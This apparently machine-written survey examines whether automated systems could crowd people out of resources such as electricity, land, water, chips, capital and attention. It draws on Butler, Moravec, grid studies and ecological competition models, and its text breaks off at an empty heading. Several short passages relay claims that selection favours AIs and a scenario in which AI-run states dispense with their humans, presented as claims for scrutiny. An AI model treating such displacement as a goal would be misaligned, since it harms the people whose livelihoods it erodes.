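# Evolutionary Dynamics of Competition Between Humans and Automated Systems for Resources

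## What competition between people and machines means

People and automated systems compete for a resource when both need it, it is scarce, and what one side takes leaves less for the other. Automated systems are AI systems together with the machines they run on or operate, such as data centre chips and warehouse robots. Both sides need electricity, land, hardware, capital and human attention. They can compete without hostility. For example, a data centre that buys up a region's spare power competes with the households there even if its owners wish them well.

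Some writers go further and claim that machines will crowd people out as one species crowds out another. Ecologists call the extreme result competitive exclusion, which Macmillan's textbook chapter *Competition occurs when individuals experience limited resources* explains as the loss of one of two species when the same resource limits them both. Whether the principle applies to people and machines depends on what terms such as "population", "resource" and "fitness" mean when one of the competitors is manufactured.

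### Butler's letter

In 1863, long before computers, Samuel Butler argued that people were breeding their own successors. Butler, an English writer then running sheep in New Zealand, had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it appeared. The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June under the pen name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He wrote that watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive them extinct, and that some machines still carried useless parts that showed their descent. He thought human use does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, and that in the course of ages people would find themselves the inferior race.

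Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. They would not starve, and would probably live better than they did in his time. Machines would treat them kindly, as a farmer looks after his stock, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them and to turn dead machines into new ones. This dependence would last until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, and Butler noted that machinery already helped to make machinery. The letter ends by calling for war to the death against every machine. Butler added that if war had become impossible, this only proved that human servitude had begun.

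Butler's machines gain supremacy because people spend more and more of their lives tending them. The argument involves no scarce resource, and nobody goes hungry as a result. Butler had written about hunger six months earlier, in a dialogue on Darwin reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), but he did not include it in his argument about machines. In the dialogue, the settlers' cats multiply while they have quail to eat, thin out the quail, and must eventually face famine.

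Butler rewrote the letter for a London paper, The Reasoner, in 1865 and again for *Erewhon* (1872), his novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machines for fear that they would supplant its people. Some reviewers took the chapters on machines for a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition, where he called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and said he was surprised that no reviewer had spotted the book they were naturally aimed at. He told Darwin privately that he meant a work of theology, Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736). He was therefore not retracting what he wrote about machines, but his remark is still a useful warning for anyone who reasons from species to machines.

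The roboticist Hans Moravec brought scarcity into the debate. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a passage from his book *Robot* about the rise of the isthmus of Panama, which connected North and South America. Within a few thousand years, placental mammals from the north had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. Moravec argued that superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, incidentally pushing their prices beyond what people could pay. He allowed for some breathing room, since governments levy taxes and could support people out of the earnings of robots. *The Limits to AIs*, an undated blog essay, describes a similar mechanism, in which AI systems displace people by competing for energy and minerals, without having to fight them.

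Moravec's premise that biological species almost never survive an encounter with a superior competitor is too strong as a general statement about nature. According to another textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Competition Is a Negative Interaction in which Species Overlap*, most species that compete also coexist, because they divide up resources or because disturbance, predators or local conditions limit the stronger one. Moravec could reply that those cases don't involve a "superior" competitor, but then his whole argument depends on showing that machines are superior in the relevant sense.

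### Populations, resources, fitness

A population is a countable set of individuals of the same kind. The unit to count is obvious for people, but for automated systems it is a choice, because a model is a file that can run as one copy or thousands at once. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 AI agents simultaneously on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Counting running copies gives a population of about 10,000, counting distinct models might give one, and both counts can drop to zero the day the job ends. Either running copies or a fixed amount of computing can serve as the unit, as long as an argument uses the same one throughout.

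A resource is something that a population uses up or occupies and that lets the population grow faster when more is available. Mussels and barnacles both need open rock, and a mussel on a patch of rock keeps barnacles off it. Temperature also affects how fast mussels grow, but mussels do not use it up, so Macmillan does not count it as a resource. Electricity and land are both resources by this definition. Populations can need the same resource without competing for it. All land animals breathe oxygen, but they never compete for it because food runs short long before oxygen does.

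Fitness, in the sense that matters here, is the rate at which a type multiplies. Butler has 500 ewes becoming 5,000 sheep under favourable circumstances; if that took seven years, the flock grew by about 39 per cent a year. The same arithmetic applies when a company does the copying. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies of model A and 1,000 of model B, and a year later runs 1,500 of A and 3,000 of B. A has multiplied by 1.5 and B by 3, so B is the fitter type. Its share of the total has gone from one half to

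(½ × 3) / (½ × 1.5 + ½ × 3) = 2/3.

Customers may have preferred B, or it may have cost less to run. The word implies nothing about strength, merit or a wish to multiply.

Two populations can compete without meeting, by using up a resource they both need. Ecologists call this exploitative competition. Macmillan describes an experiment with two species of diatom, microscopic algae with glass shells, which both need silica. Each species grew alone until its population levelled off. *Asterionella* lowered the silica in its water to 1 micromolar, while *Synedra* lowered it to 0.4, which is too little for *Asterionella* to live on. When the researcher put them together, *Asterionella* died out.

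Competitors can also interfere with each other directly. Macmillan's *Competition can occur through exploitation or direct interference* describes how long-legged ants in the deserts of New Mexico go out early in the morning and plug the nests of red harvester ants with stones and soil. The long-legged ants then collect seeds during the several hours the harvester ants need to dig themselves out. A data centre that outbids a factory for power is competing by exploitation, as the diatom *Synedra* does, whereas an automated system that cut a rival's supply would be interfering, like the long-legged ants. Nearly everything Moravec feared is exploitation.

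The same chapter covers the grey partridge, which declined in Britain for fifty years in places where pheasants also live. Researchers attribute much of the decline to a parasitic worm. Pheasants carry the worm with little harm and spread its eggs, and partridges that pick up the eggs lose weight and die. So a population shrinking where another thrives does not prove that the two compete.

### Numbers, types and choices

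Most of the confusion in arguments about people and machines comes from failing to distinguish ecological change, evolutionary change and strategic behaviour. Ecological change is a change in the number of people or machines. Evolutionary change is a change in the mix of types within one population, as when model B went from half of the firm's copies to two thirds. Strategic behaviour is making a choice based on what the other side is expected to do.

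Ecological change can happen without either of the others. For example, a power station might have 500 megawatts to sell and two customers who each want all of it. An aluminium smelter loses money on every tonne if it pays more than $40 per megawatt-hour, while a data-centre company can pay $60. The station auctions its output, the smelter drops out at $40, and the data centre gets the power. The company fills its building with identical copies of one model. The smelter closes and some of its workers move away with their families, leaving the district with more machines and fewer people.

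Nothing evolved in this example, because all the copies were of one type throughout. The customers didn't act strategically either. In an auction with rising bids, a buyer does best to stay in until the price exceeds what the power is worth to it, whatever its rivals intend.

Small additions to the example bring in evolution and strategy. If the company later runs two models in the same building and gives more of its chips to whichever earns more per kilowatt-hour, the mix of models shifts while the number of copies and the electricity bill stay the same. This is evolutionary change without ecological change. If the smelter's owner hears that a data centre is coming and signs a ten-year electricity contract first, that is strategy, and it may leave both the numbers and the types unchanged.

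Something close to the auction happened at Hawesville, Kentucky. Century Aluminum suspended its smelter there in 2022 and has since sold the site to TeraWulf, a data-centre developer, according to the Mining.com column *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminum smelter shuts*. Smelters look for power at $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour, according to a speaker quoted by S&P Global. E&E News' *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* reports that technology companies will sign contracts at much higher prices than aluminium makers can afford on their thin margins.

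The case is weaker evidence for the claim than it first seems. Century stopped production because energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, so data centres can at most help to explain why the plant never reopened. The partridge case had the same problem. People also own both the data centre and the smelter, and the column records the loss of a plant, not of a population. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) estimates from a model of US power markets that existing data centres have raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 per cent on average, and by substantially more in regions that host many of them. The effect on household bills is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the AI buildout will raise electricity costs by 6 per cent between 2026 and 2027, but also a working paper from the Electric Power Research Institute that complicates the link. Increases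 of this size hurt people on low incomes, but they are much too small to make necessities unaffordable for everyone, as in Moravec's scenario.

Moravec's argument is ecological, and in it competition works through prices. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a mainly evolutionary argument about which kinds of AI system will spread. That sort of evolution needs types that vary, pass on their traits, and survive or multiply at different rates because of those traits. The forum post *The Selfish Machine* lists these conditions, which come from the biologist Richard Lewontin and do not include intention.

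Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* combines selection, strategy and population decline in one scenario. Two AI-run states no longer need human labour. One spends its wealth on pleasing its people, and the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger (selection among states, not machines), may take over the first (strategy), and may finally dispense with its humans (a deliberate population decline). Each step needs its own evidence, so a reader can accept the first and reject the last.

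### What a game is

Analysing strategic behaviour requires game theory rather than population counts. A game describes a situation in which each party's result depends on what the others do. The parties, called players, choose among strategies, the courses of action open to them, and each combination of strategies gives each player a payoff. Payoffs may be in money, electricity or, when the players are types in a population, fitness.

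Suppose a city utility and a data-centre company draw on the same power line. Each can either take only what it needs or reserve spare capacity in case the other takes too much. The payoffs below are invented and given in millions of dollars a year, with the utility's listed first.

| | Company takes what it needs | Company reserves spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Utility takes what it needs** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
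| **Utility reserves spare capacity** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If the utility and the company both take only what they need, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by reserving, so that combination is not an equilibrium. If both reserve, either side lowers its payoff from 2 to 1 by switching alone. Both reserving is therefore the equilibrium, and choices will settle there even though each side would earn more if neither reserved.

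The definition also limits where game theory applies. The smelter and the data centre in the auction are not in a game of any interest, because the best choice for each does not depend on what the other does. An automated system is a player only when its behaviour responds to what others do or are likely to do. If a thousand copies of a model answer whatever requests arrive, the copies are a population and their owner is the player.

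### The questions to settle

Judging the claim that machines will outcompete people requires answering several questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. Which resources do people and automated systems both need, and which of them are short? If none is, there is no competition to model.
2. When two populations share a limited resource, under what conditions does one eliminate the other, and under what conditions do both persist?
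3. What changes when the resource has a price, when people earn wages, and when people own the machines?
4. Do automated systems evolve by natural selection, or do people select them, as breeders select cattle?
5. If selection is at work, does it favour systems that help people? Butler's guess about dependence belongs here, and Lo and Zhao have built a model on it.
6. When does fighting over a resource pay better than sharing it or giving way, and which of these habits would spread?
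7. If both sides can foresee a fight and what it would cost, do they trade, divide the resource, or fight anyway?
8. Do the models fit the cases that people have actually observed, in nature and in markets?

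## Finding the contested resources and measuring the demand

We can find out whether people and machines compete by listing what each needs. People need care from others, as well as food, water, shelter and warmth, which most adults need paid work to get. Running copies of an AI model takes chips, memory, electricity, cooling, a building, and an owner or customer who pays for it all. Different needs on the two lists can depend on the same resources. Cropland that grows food can also be used for a solar farm, and a heater in a flat may use the same power line as a server hall.

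A resource is contested if it is shared, scarce and hard to substitute. It is shared if both populations draw on the same supply. A household in Kenya and a data centre in Virginia both use electricity, but they don't share a supply because no line connects them. Rising prices and queues are signs of scarcity. A resource is substitutable if one side can switch to something else at a cost it can bear. A company that cannot get a grid connection may be able to burn gas on site, while a family in a rented flat usually has to take the power its utility sells.

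Competition does more harm when people cannot live without the resource, and when using it destroys it. A kilowatt-hour can be used only once, whereas a later owner could in principle farm the land under a server hall again. These two properties of each resource are a starting point for estimating competition coefficients, which measure how strongly one population holds back another.

### Electricity

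Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3 per cent of world demand, which implies a world total of roughly 32,000 TWh. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that world demand grew by 3 per cent in 2025. If it keeps growing at that rate until 2030, the 2025 total was about 27,000 TWh, and data centres used a little under 2 per cent of it. Much of the data centres' consumption was unrelated to AI, but consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, against 17 per cent for all data centres.

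The 2030 figure is uncertain because two large trends have opposite effects on energy demand. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But people are also turning to video generation and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). Both can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

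Data centres use two per cent of the world's electricity, a share that matters mainly because they cluster. E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* reports that they use about 4.5 per cent of US electricity and 25 per cent of Virginia's, and that the Electric Power Research Institute expects their share in Virginia to reach 41 to 59 per cent by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) gives a central estimate of 11.8 per cent for their national share by 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3. In Britain, 140 proposed schemes could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's present peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will not build all of these, and some apply for more power than they ever use.

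The scarce resource is often the grid connection rather than the energy. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices than through grid reinforcement*, simulated what would happen if developers completed all 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas, which would draw up to 38.9 GW by 2030. Other demand on the main Texas grid ranged from about 35 to 85 GW at the height of summer 2023. Without new plants or lines, unmet demand in the simulation equalled 9.5 to 13.4 per cent of the energy delivered. The shortfall depended on location. Adding 5 GW near Houston left 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet in a season, while adding it at Childress, a small town in the north-west of the state, left 18,700 gigawatt-hours unmet.

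On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to approvals for connecting large data centres to the grid while the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, audits the projects. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes the scope. ERCOT said it could refuse connections only to sites asking for at least 75 megawatts, which left out smaller data centres and those building their own power plants. On 21 September Abbott partly closed this gap by ordering the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, as *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (KERA News, 2026) reports. ERCOT expected to finish its audit in December. The order has no fixed end date, according to *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (National Law Review,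 2026), and Abbott also told the utility regulator to make data centres pay for the grid equipment they need.

The pause matters for any argument from ecology because a governor was able to suspend new connections for data centres within a day, whereas the diatom *Asterionella* could not suspend its rival's supply of silica. Anyone who forecasts crowding out has to explain why people would stop using this power to suspend supply, or lose it.

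Data-centre operators can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of gas plants at data-centre sites by 2030, mostly in the United States. But a site without a grid connection has to build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand requires, to guard against outages. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and utilities need turbines too, so on-site gas plants shift some of the competition from grid connections to turbines.

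### The effect on household bills

Researchers disagree about household bills partly because a large new customer pushes the retail price both up and down. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $600 million a year and sells 10 TWh, or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Fuel and other running costs add 5 cents, so the price is 11 cents. A data centre then buys another 2 TWh. The operator has to run more expensive plants, which raises running costs to 5.5 cents, but the fixed costs are now spread over 12 TWh and fall to 5 cents, so the price drops to 10.5 cents. If the data centre also needs new lines costing $150 million a year, fixed costs come to 6.25 cents and the price rises to 11.75 cents. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same customer can lower bills on a grid with spare capacity and raise them on one that needs new lines.

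Kay and colleagues' earlier-mentioned estimate of a 2 to 6 per cent rise in wholesale prices covers only the ways data centres push prices up. They calculated which US power plants would have met demand most cheaply in each hour from 2021 to 2025, then removed the data centres' estimated demand and calculated again. Both runs use the same weather and gas prices, so these cannot explain the difference. By late summer 2025, data centre demand had raised the cost of the last plant switched on by about $0.50 to $2 per megawatt-hour nationwide. The rise was about $5 in the region that includes northern Virginia and less than $1 in Texas, which has added plants faster than any other state. The method leaves out any saving from shared fixed costs and any plant that companies built because data centres were coming. Operators do not publish how hard they run their sites, so Kay and colleagues had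 to assume it. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) quotes a higher national figure, 6.9 per cent by 2025, from a working paper also by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, so the estimate may have gone up since March.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), two of whom are from EPRI, reached the opposite conclusion about retail prices in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* Simply comparing states would mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. They therefore used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. They took this to affect where data centres go without separately affecting electricity prices, since fibre-optic cables tend to follow the highways and data centres tend to follow the cables. On this basis, they estimate that each 10 per cent increase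 in data-centre capacity between 2015 and 2024 lowered household prices by about 0.4 per cent.

That result depends on the assumption that highways affect electricity prices through no other route once population and economic output are controlled for, which nobody can test directly. Because the 1947 plan is fixed, the method also cannot remove every lasting difference between states. An ordinary regression that does remove them gives an effect close to zero. In the 2019–2024 data, the highway estimate is about half as large. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the effect, and those shortages have worsened since 2024.

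Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, studied utilities instead of states. They linked the arrival of data centres between 2010 and 2024 to each utility's prices and investments, and found that rates rose by 2.1 per cent for households and 2.7 per cent for all customers. At investor-owned utilities, rates for all customers rose by 5.6 per cent. At the average US household price for July 2026, which EconoTimes gives as 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 2.1 per cent increase adds a little under $4 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The increase was smaller where utilities used their existing equipment more fully. Meeks and Watten therefore agree on how a new customer can hold prices down, but disagree on whether that usually happened. The utility-level estimate seems more convincing for bills, because utilities set rates for their own customers and not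 for a state.

Rana, Kaps and Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, also studied 42 utilities, using a statistical comparison to estimate what prices would have been without 385 data centres. They attribute $1.70 per megawatt-hour of the rise in household prices between 2020 and 2025 to the data centres, about 4 per cent of the total, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. The effect on industrial prices was three times as large. The increase came from colocation centres, which rent space to many businesses, and the researchers saw no clear increase from sites owned by the big technology companies.

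Statewide averages can hide local shortages of grid capacity. A Cornell University study in *Nature Energy*, described in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* (2026), put the rise in wholesale electricity prices around Dallas and Fort Worth at almost 17 per cent in 2025. Kay and colleagues' figure for Texas is far lower, probably in part because their model treats nearly the whole state as one market without transmission bottlenecks and so cannot capture a shortage in one city. The Cornell study also found that data centres caused $8.25 billion of the grid spending on four large networks in 2025 and paid 38 per cent of it, as Kantra reports in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*. Because the rules divide costs by past consumption, data centres that have not yet been built are assigned no share.

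Forecast increases in electricity prices are higher than any that researchers have measured. Zhou and colleagues estimate that prices for Texas households would rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the summer half of the year if developers build every announced data centre project. That is about 9 per cent of the current national average price. Two-thirds of the increase would come through the wholesale market. If developers are allowed to build gas plants next to the data centres, the increase falls to 0.92 cents. A quarter of the announced load would still cause about 60 per cent of the wholesale effect.

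Who pays some of these costs is now a political decision. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to pay power plants in advance for being ready at peak times. Its independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of four auctions to data centres, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions*, although PJM had earlier estimated that rising capacity costs would add only 1.5 to 5 per cent to some household bills. In March 2026 seven technology companies signed a voluntary White House pledge to cover the cost of the power and grid upgrades they need. In July a committee of the House of Representatives voted 52–0 for a bill that would require state regulators to consider ways of making data centres pay, as HEC Paris' *AI data centers amplify grid and energy price risks* reports.

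### Land and water

Crowding out looks most plausible, in theory, for land, because the same sunny field can feed a person or power a chip. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland for 8 billion people, or 0.2 hectares (2,000 square metres) each. A solar farm in a fairly sunny place delivers about 100 kilowatt-hours a year for each square metre of its site, including the gaps between the panels. These cropland and solar figures are round assumptions that a reader can replace with local ones. An accelerator, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year if it draws 1 kilowatt around the clock.

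Land for one accelerator = 8,760 / 100 ≈ 88 square metres

Accelerators per person's cropland = 2,000 / 88 ≈ 23

A person's food supplies about 100 watts, a tenth of what the accelerator draws, but the person needs 23 times as much land. Crops store only a small part of the sunlight that falls on them, and farmers grow much of the harvest for animals or fuel.

The comparison leaves out most of what would decide a real contest over land. An accelerator also needs other server parts and cooling, and if these add half as much power again, the 23 becomes 15. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so the site needs batteries or a second supply. In a cloudy country the panels may yield half as much. These corrections all favour the person, but a much larger one favours peaceful coexistence, because the panels can go on roofs or in deserts instead of cropland. Nuclear and gas plants also take far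 less space for the same energy.

The total land needed is also small at present. Generating all 950 TWh that the IEA projects for data centres in 2030 on solar farms of this kind would take 950,000 hectares. That is 0.06 per cent of the world's cropland, enough to feed nearly 5 million people. If demand kept doubling every five years and all the panels were built on cropland, they would cover a tenth of the world's cropland in the late 2060s. Neither assumption is likely, but the calculation shows that the land argument depends on decades of unbroken growth.

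People cannot live without water, and its scarcity varies from river to river, so a world total would mean little. Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, which removes it from the local supply. Texas officials do not know how much water data centres in the state consume. In September, Governor Abbott told the state's water board to audit that consumption and take action against operators that had failed to report it, according to National Law Review. The survey covers more than 400 data centres, and the state will keep each company's answers confidential. Operators can use less water by recirculating it in a closed loop, but this usually takes more electricity.

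### Chips, memory and capital

High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in AI chips, is in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers make it from the same kind of silicon wafers as the memory in phones and laptops, so wafers used for data centres are not available for consumer goods. People want these goods but would survive without them. Automated systems depend much more on their chips, which wear out or become obsolete within some years, so the owner has to keep buying new ones just to keep the same number of copies running.

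Capital is only occupied, meaning that money invested in a data centre cannot build flats in the meantime. Five technology companies spent over $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, more than the world invests in producing oil and gas, and the IEA expects their spending to rise by a further 75 per cent in 2026. The companies cannot fund this from their own cash, so they have to raise money from investors. Capital is the only resource on the list that people could withdraw without passing a law or cutting a cable, and construction would slow if investors came to doubt the returns.

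### Paid work and attention

An AI system's owner needs income to keep it running, and that income may come from customers who used to pay people for the same work. In that sense, both populations depend on paid work. Unlike a day's electricity, the amount of work is not fixed. The Cornell researchers estimated that each gigawatt of data-centre capacity could support about 15,000 jobs, 2,700 of them directly, according to Kantra. The estimate does not account for jobs replaced by the software that data centres run. The effect on wages depends on prices and on who owns the machines.

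Human attention, by contrast, is limited to at most 24 hours per person per day. People used to write slowly enough that readers could more or less keep up. Today's data-centre electricity could generate more simple text in a year than the world's entire adult population could read, according to slides for the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). An hour spent on machine output can't be spent on a neighbour or a child, and small children cannot live without care. But machines can read what other machines write, which takes no human time, so the volume of AI text is a poor measure of how much human attention it uses.

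| Resource | Present overlap | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | High around data-centre clusters, low worldwide | Announced projects going ahead on full grids; households paying for new lines | New plants and lines; sites that cut their use at peak times; charging data centres the full cost |
| Land | Low | Decades of growth in demand, met by solar farms on cropland | Panels on roofs and deserts; nuclear power; more efficient chips |
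| Water | Unknown in total, possibly high in dry areas | Evaporative cooling in places short of water | Closed-loop cooling; siting in wetter regions |
| Chips and memory | High for memory until at least the end of 2027, but not for anything people need to survive | Faster growth in AI use than in factory capacity | New factories; models that need less memory |
| Capital | Moderate, and growing with the size of the investments | Higher expected returns from AI than from housing or other industry | Investors losing confidence |
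| Paid work | Uncertain | Systems that do whole jobs more cheaply than people | New kinds of work; tasks that customers want people to do |
| Human attention | Moderate, and hard to measure | More AI output aimed at human readers and viewers | Output that only machines read; tools that filter what reaches people |

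## Modelling two populations that share a limited resource

People and machines compete when they use the same electricity or memory chips, but this overlap alone isn't enough to predict whether both will survive. Ecologists have two standard models for that question. The Lotka–Volterra competition equations track only the size of each population and how strongly each limits the other's growth. Consumer–resource models also track how much of the resource is left, and they explain where the numbers in the Lotka–Volterra equations come from. The figures for people and machines in the examples below are invented.

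### The Lotka–Volterra equations

A small population with plenty of room grows at a steady rate per member. Its growth slows as the room fills up and stops at the carrying capacity. If N is the size of the population, r its growth rate when small and K its carrying capacity, the simplest formula that behaves this way is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left side, dN/dt, is the number of members the population gains per year. The bracket is the fraction of the carrying capacity still unused, so a population of 4 with a carrying capacity of 10 grows at 60 per cent of its full rate.

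The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra and the American demographer Alfred Lotka worked out what happens when a second population takes up some of the same room. The form used here follows the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). For H people and A machines:

dH/dt = rH(1 − (H + aA)/K)

dA/dt = sA(1 − (A + bH)/L)

The growth rates of people and machines are r and s, and K and L are the carrying capacities that each population would reach alone. We can count people in billions and machines in units of a fixed amount of computing. The competition coefficient a converts machines into the number of people who would slow human growth by the same amount. If a is 0.6, one unit of machines has the same effect as another 0.6 billion people. The coefficient b measures the effect of people on machines in the same way. Gause explained that a coefficient is zero when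 two species live off different things and close to one when they use the same things about equally. It is large when each competitor eats a lot or produces a lot of waste.

The outcome depends on whether each population can grow when it is rare. When machines are at their carrying capacity and only a few people remain, the human population grows at a rate of r(1 − aL/K). It recovers if aL is less than K, which means that the machines leave some room free. When humans are at their carrying capacity, a few machines multiply at a rate of s(1 − bK/L), so they spread if bK is less than L. These two conditions give four outcomes.

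| | Machines can grow when rare (bK < L) | Machines cannot grow when rare (bK > L) |
|---|---|---|
| **People can grow when rare (aL < K)** | Both persist | People exclude machines |
| **People cannot grow when rare (aL > K)** | Machines exclude people | Whichever population has a large enough head start excludes the other |

Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, show that in a wide class of models, two species will coexist if each can grow when rare. Species can sometimes coexist without meeting this condition, because some fail to establish themselves from a few individuals but succeed from many. Evolutionary game theory uses a similar test for whether a rare strategy can spread.

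Suppose K is 10 billion people, L is 20 units of machines, a is 0.6 and b is 0.5. A full population of machines takes up room for 0.6 × 20 = 12 billion people, but there is only room for 10 billion, so people cannot recover once they are rare. A full population of people takes up 0.5 × 10 = 5 of the machines' 20 units of room, so machines can always spread. Machines therefore exclude people.

If a falls to 0.3, a full population of machines takes up room for only 6 billion people, and people can grow when rare. The populations settle where both brackets equal zero:

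H + 0.3A = 10 and A + 0.5H = 20, so H ≈ 4.7 and A ≈ 17.6

Both populations persist, but the human population is less than half what it would be without machines. At a = 0.45, the human population would still persist at about 1.3 billion. A forecast of coexistence therefore does not rule out the loss of most of the human population.

Machines can also exclude people without each machine becoming more harmful. If a stays at 0.3 but the machines' carrying capacity doubles to 40, they again take up room for 12 billion people. Showing that each data centre has only a small effect on people is therefore not enough without an estimate of how many data centres there will be.

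A head start decides the result if each population has a strong effect on the other. If a stays at 0.6 but b rises to 2.5, ten billion people take up 25 units of the machines' room, which is more than the 20 available, so a few machines cannot spread. A full population of machines would also keep a small human population from recovering. The populations could in theory balance at 4 billion people and 10 units of machines, but after any small change, one would displace the other.

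The growth rates r and s do not appear in any of the conditions in the table. A company can start thousands of copies of a model in an afternoon, but in these equations such fast growth mainly affects how soon the outcome is reached. It can decide which population wins only where the outcome depends on the starting numbers. Reaching the outcome may also take a long time. If r is 0.03 a year, people in the example with a = 0.6 eventually decline by 0.6 per cent a year, which halves their number about every 115 years.

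### The lowest resource requirement wins

The Lotka–Volterra equations take a and b as given. The American ecologists Robert MacArthur and David Tilman developed models in which populations affect each other only by using up a resource. Let R be the amount of the resource that is still unused, such as the spare power on a grid. The members of a population multiply faster as R rises, up to a limit, and the population loses a fixed share of its members each year:

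growth per member = μR/(k + R) − m

The maximum rate at which members can multiply is μ, and they multiply at half that rate when the resource is at level k, which is unrelated to the carrying capacity K. The loss rate m covers people who die and machines that break down or become obsolete.

A population holds steady when its gains equal its losses. That happens at a resource level that ecologists call R* ("R star"):

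μR*/(k + R*) = m, so μR* = mk + mR*, and R* = mk/(μ − m)

A population grows when the resource level is above R* and shrinks when it is below. If people have μ = 0.03, m = 0.01 and k = 10, their R* is 0.01 × 10 / 0.02 = 5. If machines have μ = 0.5, m = 0.2 and k = 5, their R* is 0.2 × 5 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3.

Without machines, people would multiply until they had drawn the resource level, R, down to 5. If a few machines then arrive, their number at first grows by 5 per cent a year. This lowers R further, and people begin to die faster than they are born. The number of machines grows until R reaches 3.3. The human population then declines by 0.25 per cent a year, halving about every 280 years, and nothing in the model reverses this.

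Machines can lose, however, if their hardware wears out fast enough. If m rises from 0.2 to 0.3, their R* becomes 0.3 × 5 / 0.2 = 7.5. Machines alone would leave 7.5 units of the resource unused, which is enough for the human population to grow. People would then draw the resource down to 5 units, and at that level the machine population shrinks by 5 per cent a year until it disappears. This happens even though, with unlimited resources, machines would grow by 20 per cent a year and people by only 2 per cent. Machines lose whenever m exceeds 0.25, which means their hardware lasts less than four years on average.

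Intelligence and speed therefore matter in this model only if they change μ, k or m. *The Limits to AIs* predicts that AI systems will win on efficiency because they think faster and compute more than people. But a fast system that needs a lot of cheap power to cover its costs has a high R*, so the model predicts that it will lose to a slower system that can survive on less.

The formula for R* does not include the supply of the resource either. If the supply permanently doubles, the winner becomes more numerous and draws the resource back down to the same level as before, so building power plants would not by itself save the losing population.

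Biologists have tested the rule mostly on microbes, often in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of nutrients and an equal outflow. *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (2017) derives the result for any number of species without assuming a particular formula for growth. A biologist can measure each species' R* while it grows alone and predict the winner before the species meet. According to *Competition between phytoplankton and bacteria* (2012), the prediction also held in a lake, where the species with the lowest requirement for phosphate or silicate won when that nutrient was scarce.

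*Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* reports that about three quarters of the tests in one review supported Tilman's theory, and that 23 of 25 phytoplankton studies strongly supported it. The evidence for animals is much thinner. In *Competitive Abilities in Experimental Microcosms Are Accurately Predicted by a Demographic Index*, Murrell and Juliano (2012) explain that species with long or complicated lives are hard to keep in an experiment until their numbers settle. They worked around this by estimating R* for three mosquito species from a single generation. People live far longer than mosquitoes, and no experiment has come close to testing the theory on them.

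The rule also assumes constant conditions. *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models* (2022) describes a trade-off between gleaners, which survive on little, and opportunists, which grow fast when there is plenty. If conditions alternate regularly between scarcity and plenty, both can survive. Electricity supply varies in this way, with a surplus on sunny afternoons and shortages on winter evenings.

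### Why one shared resource leaves one survivor

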